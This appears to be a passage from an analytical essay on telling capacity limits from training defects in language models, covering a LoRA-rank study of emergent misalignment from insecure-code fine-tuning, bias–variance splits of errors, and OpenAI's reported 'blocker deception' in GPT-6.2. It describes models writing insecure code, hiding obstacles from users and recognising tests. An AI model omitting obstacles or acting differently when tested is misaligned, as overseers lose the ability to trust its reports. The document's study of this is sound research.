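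Betley and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin tables to each table of parameters. The adapter's *rank* is the width of the thin tables. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, which has 25 million parameters, an adapter has 20,000 parameters at rank 2, 500,000 at rank 50 and about 5.1 million at rank 512.

Cundy hypothesizes that a small adapter has little room to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code. Strengthening a malicious character that the model already represents would need less room and would also make insecure code more likely. Misalignment should therefore be greatest at intermediate ranks, because an adapter with a very low rank should learn too little even to strengthen the character, and one with a high rank should be able to learn the specific skill.

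Cundy trained adapters of 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model, with three random starts for each rank. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Average misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell, as the hypothesis predicted.

The evidence for the peak is weak. About 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions produced most of the effect. Even with 1,000 answers from each of two models, the difference between rates of 1% and 2% is less than two standard errors. Other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which a shortage of capacity alone would not explain.

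Cundy's scoring method may have contributed to the fall at high ranks. Cundy counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent enough. Models that had learned the task better replied more often with pieces of code, which tended to get low coherence scores. Cundy also stored the model at lower precision for ranks above 192 to save memory, so those runs differ from the others in precision as well as rank.

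If the peak is real, it shows why a test of capacity needs many adapter sizes. Comparing only ranks 2 and 48 would suggest that more capacity makes the model more misaligned, and comparing only ranks 48 and 512 would suggest the opposite. The smallest adapters had barely learned the task, so their low misalignment has a different cause from that of the largest. Full fine-tuning on the same data would be a stronger test of the hypothesis, but Cundy's software could not fit it in memory.

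### Whether consistent errors reveal the cause

A model can make the same mistake every time or a different one each time, and this might seem to help with the diagnosis. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by asking a model each question at least 30 times and splitting its errors according to

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The variance share is the fraction of the error that comes from variance, ranging from 0 if the errors are fully systematic to 1 if they are fully random.

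If a behaviour either happens or does not, such as replying in Portuguese, and the model does it with probability q, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). The variance's share of the error is therefore q, which is also the success rate, so for a single request the share gives no further information.

Measured over many requests, the variance share can distinguish between models with the same success rate. It is 0.5 for a model that succeeds half the time on every request, and 0 for a model that always succeeds on half the requests and never on the rest. In the second case, the developer can look for what the failing requests have in common. If they are all about code, the training examples may not have covered such requests.

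Even so, the consistency of errors is only a weak signal, because a capacity trade-off can produce either random or systematic errors. A network that has not stored a person's university may name a different one each time or always name the most common one. Conflicting training examples lead to random answers if the model samples from its probabilities, and systematic ones if the developer always takes the most probable answer. Defects of generalization usually cause systematic errors, but limited capacity and conflicting examples can cause them too.

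Question difficulty and reasoning length also change the variance share. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general knowledge. As the models grew, errors on easy questions became more systematic and errors on the hardest became more random, although the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors were more random when models reasoned longer or took more actions, which they call their most robust finding. A developer could therefore see consistency change for reasons unrelated to a shortage of parameters.

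Averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging can reduce random errors without retraining, but it takes more computation and works only if the model can try a task several times before anything irreversible happens.

Statisticians traditionally estimate bias and variance by retraining a model, whereas Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied its prompts and samples. Retraining would provide more evidence about the cause of a failure. If the model learns the missing behaviour from some random starts without getting worse at anything else, its failures from the other starts are defects of the training search.

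### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". Instructions added in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

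Although one score improved and another got worse, as in a trade-off, the comparison is between different models, so it does not show that the better conduct at work caused the omissions. The effect of the instructions is more informative. A short instruction cannot teach a model what an obstacle is, so the models must often have been able to recognise and report one already. This makes it very unlikely that they lacked the skill entirely, and suggests that they failed to apply it.

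The instructions' effect on other aspects of performance was not measured. Running the same tasks with and without the instructions would show whether they make the models finish less work, write longer reports or mention obstacles that do not exist. Without those figures, the improvement could be a repair that makes nothing else worse or a move along the Pareto front. Another possibility is that training set conflicting targets by rewarding reports that sounded successful as well as reports that were complete.

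OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a two-sided measurement for another behaviour. It charts how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This shows that the model did not become safer by refusing more requests of every kind. It does not show how close GPT-6 Astra is to the best possible result for its size. A similar chart for GPT-6.2, plotting reported obstacles against completed work and false alarms, would supply much of the missing evidence about that model.

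### When only the finished model is available

Someone who cannot retrain a model can still test prompts. The best design compares the model's responses to the same new requests with and without a short instruction, and scores every behaviour that the instruction might harm. If the instruction restores the failed behaviour without harming the others, a shortage of capacity is an unlikely explanation, though this result does not show which part of the training went wrong.

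Testing the failed behaviour in the shortest possible prompt also helps. If the model explains code in Portuguese when asked for nothing else, but switches to English in a long conversation with many files, the length or content of the prompt is part of the cause. If it fails even in the short prompt, the cause is something else.

The outsider can then compare the failure with what the model does well. A model that solves rare and difficult programming problems and writes good Portuguese, but explains simple code in English when it should use Portuguese, has lost a behaviour that should need very little capacity. If the network's size is public, a rough count of bits can show whether missing facts could have filled a noticeable part of it.

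Comparing published models of different sizes is a weak version of the size test, because the models often differ in training too. Samples from one model can show which requests fail consistently, but the failure rate on purpose-built test cases is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Tests can also change the behaviour they measure if the model recognises that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising a test than GPT-6 Astra did.

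If the parameters are public, researchers can look for the missing knowledge with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract it from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A weaker result shows only that the information is harder to extract with the probe, as *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* warns. Researchers can also edit the parameters. If removing a harmful change restores the behaviour on new items and leaves other scores intact, they have found a better network of the same size without any training.

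Nobody outside OpenAI can raise a loss weight or search for a better network without access to the parameters. OpenAI could settle whether GPT-6.2's failure to report obstacles is a trade-off or a defect by repeating the model's post-training with a larger reward for complete reports and publishing how every other score changed.
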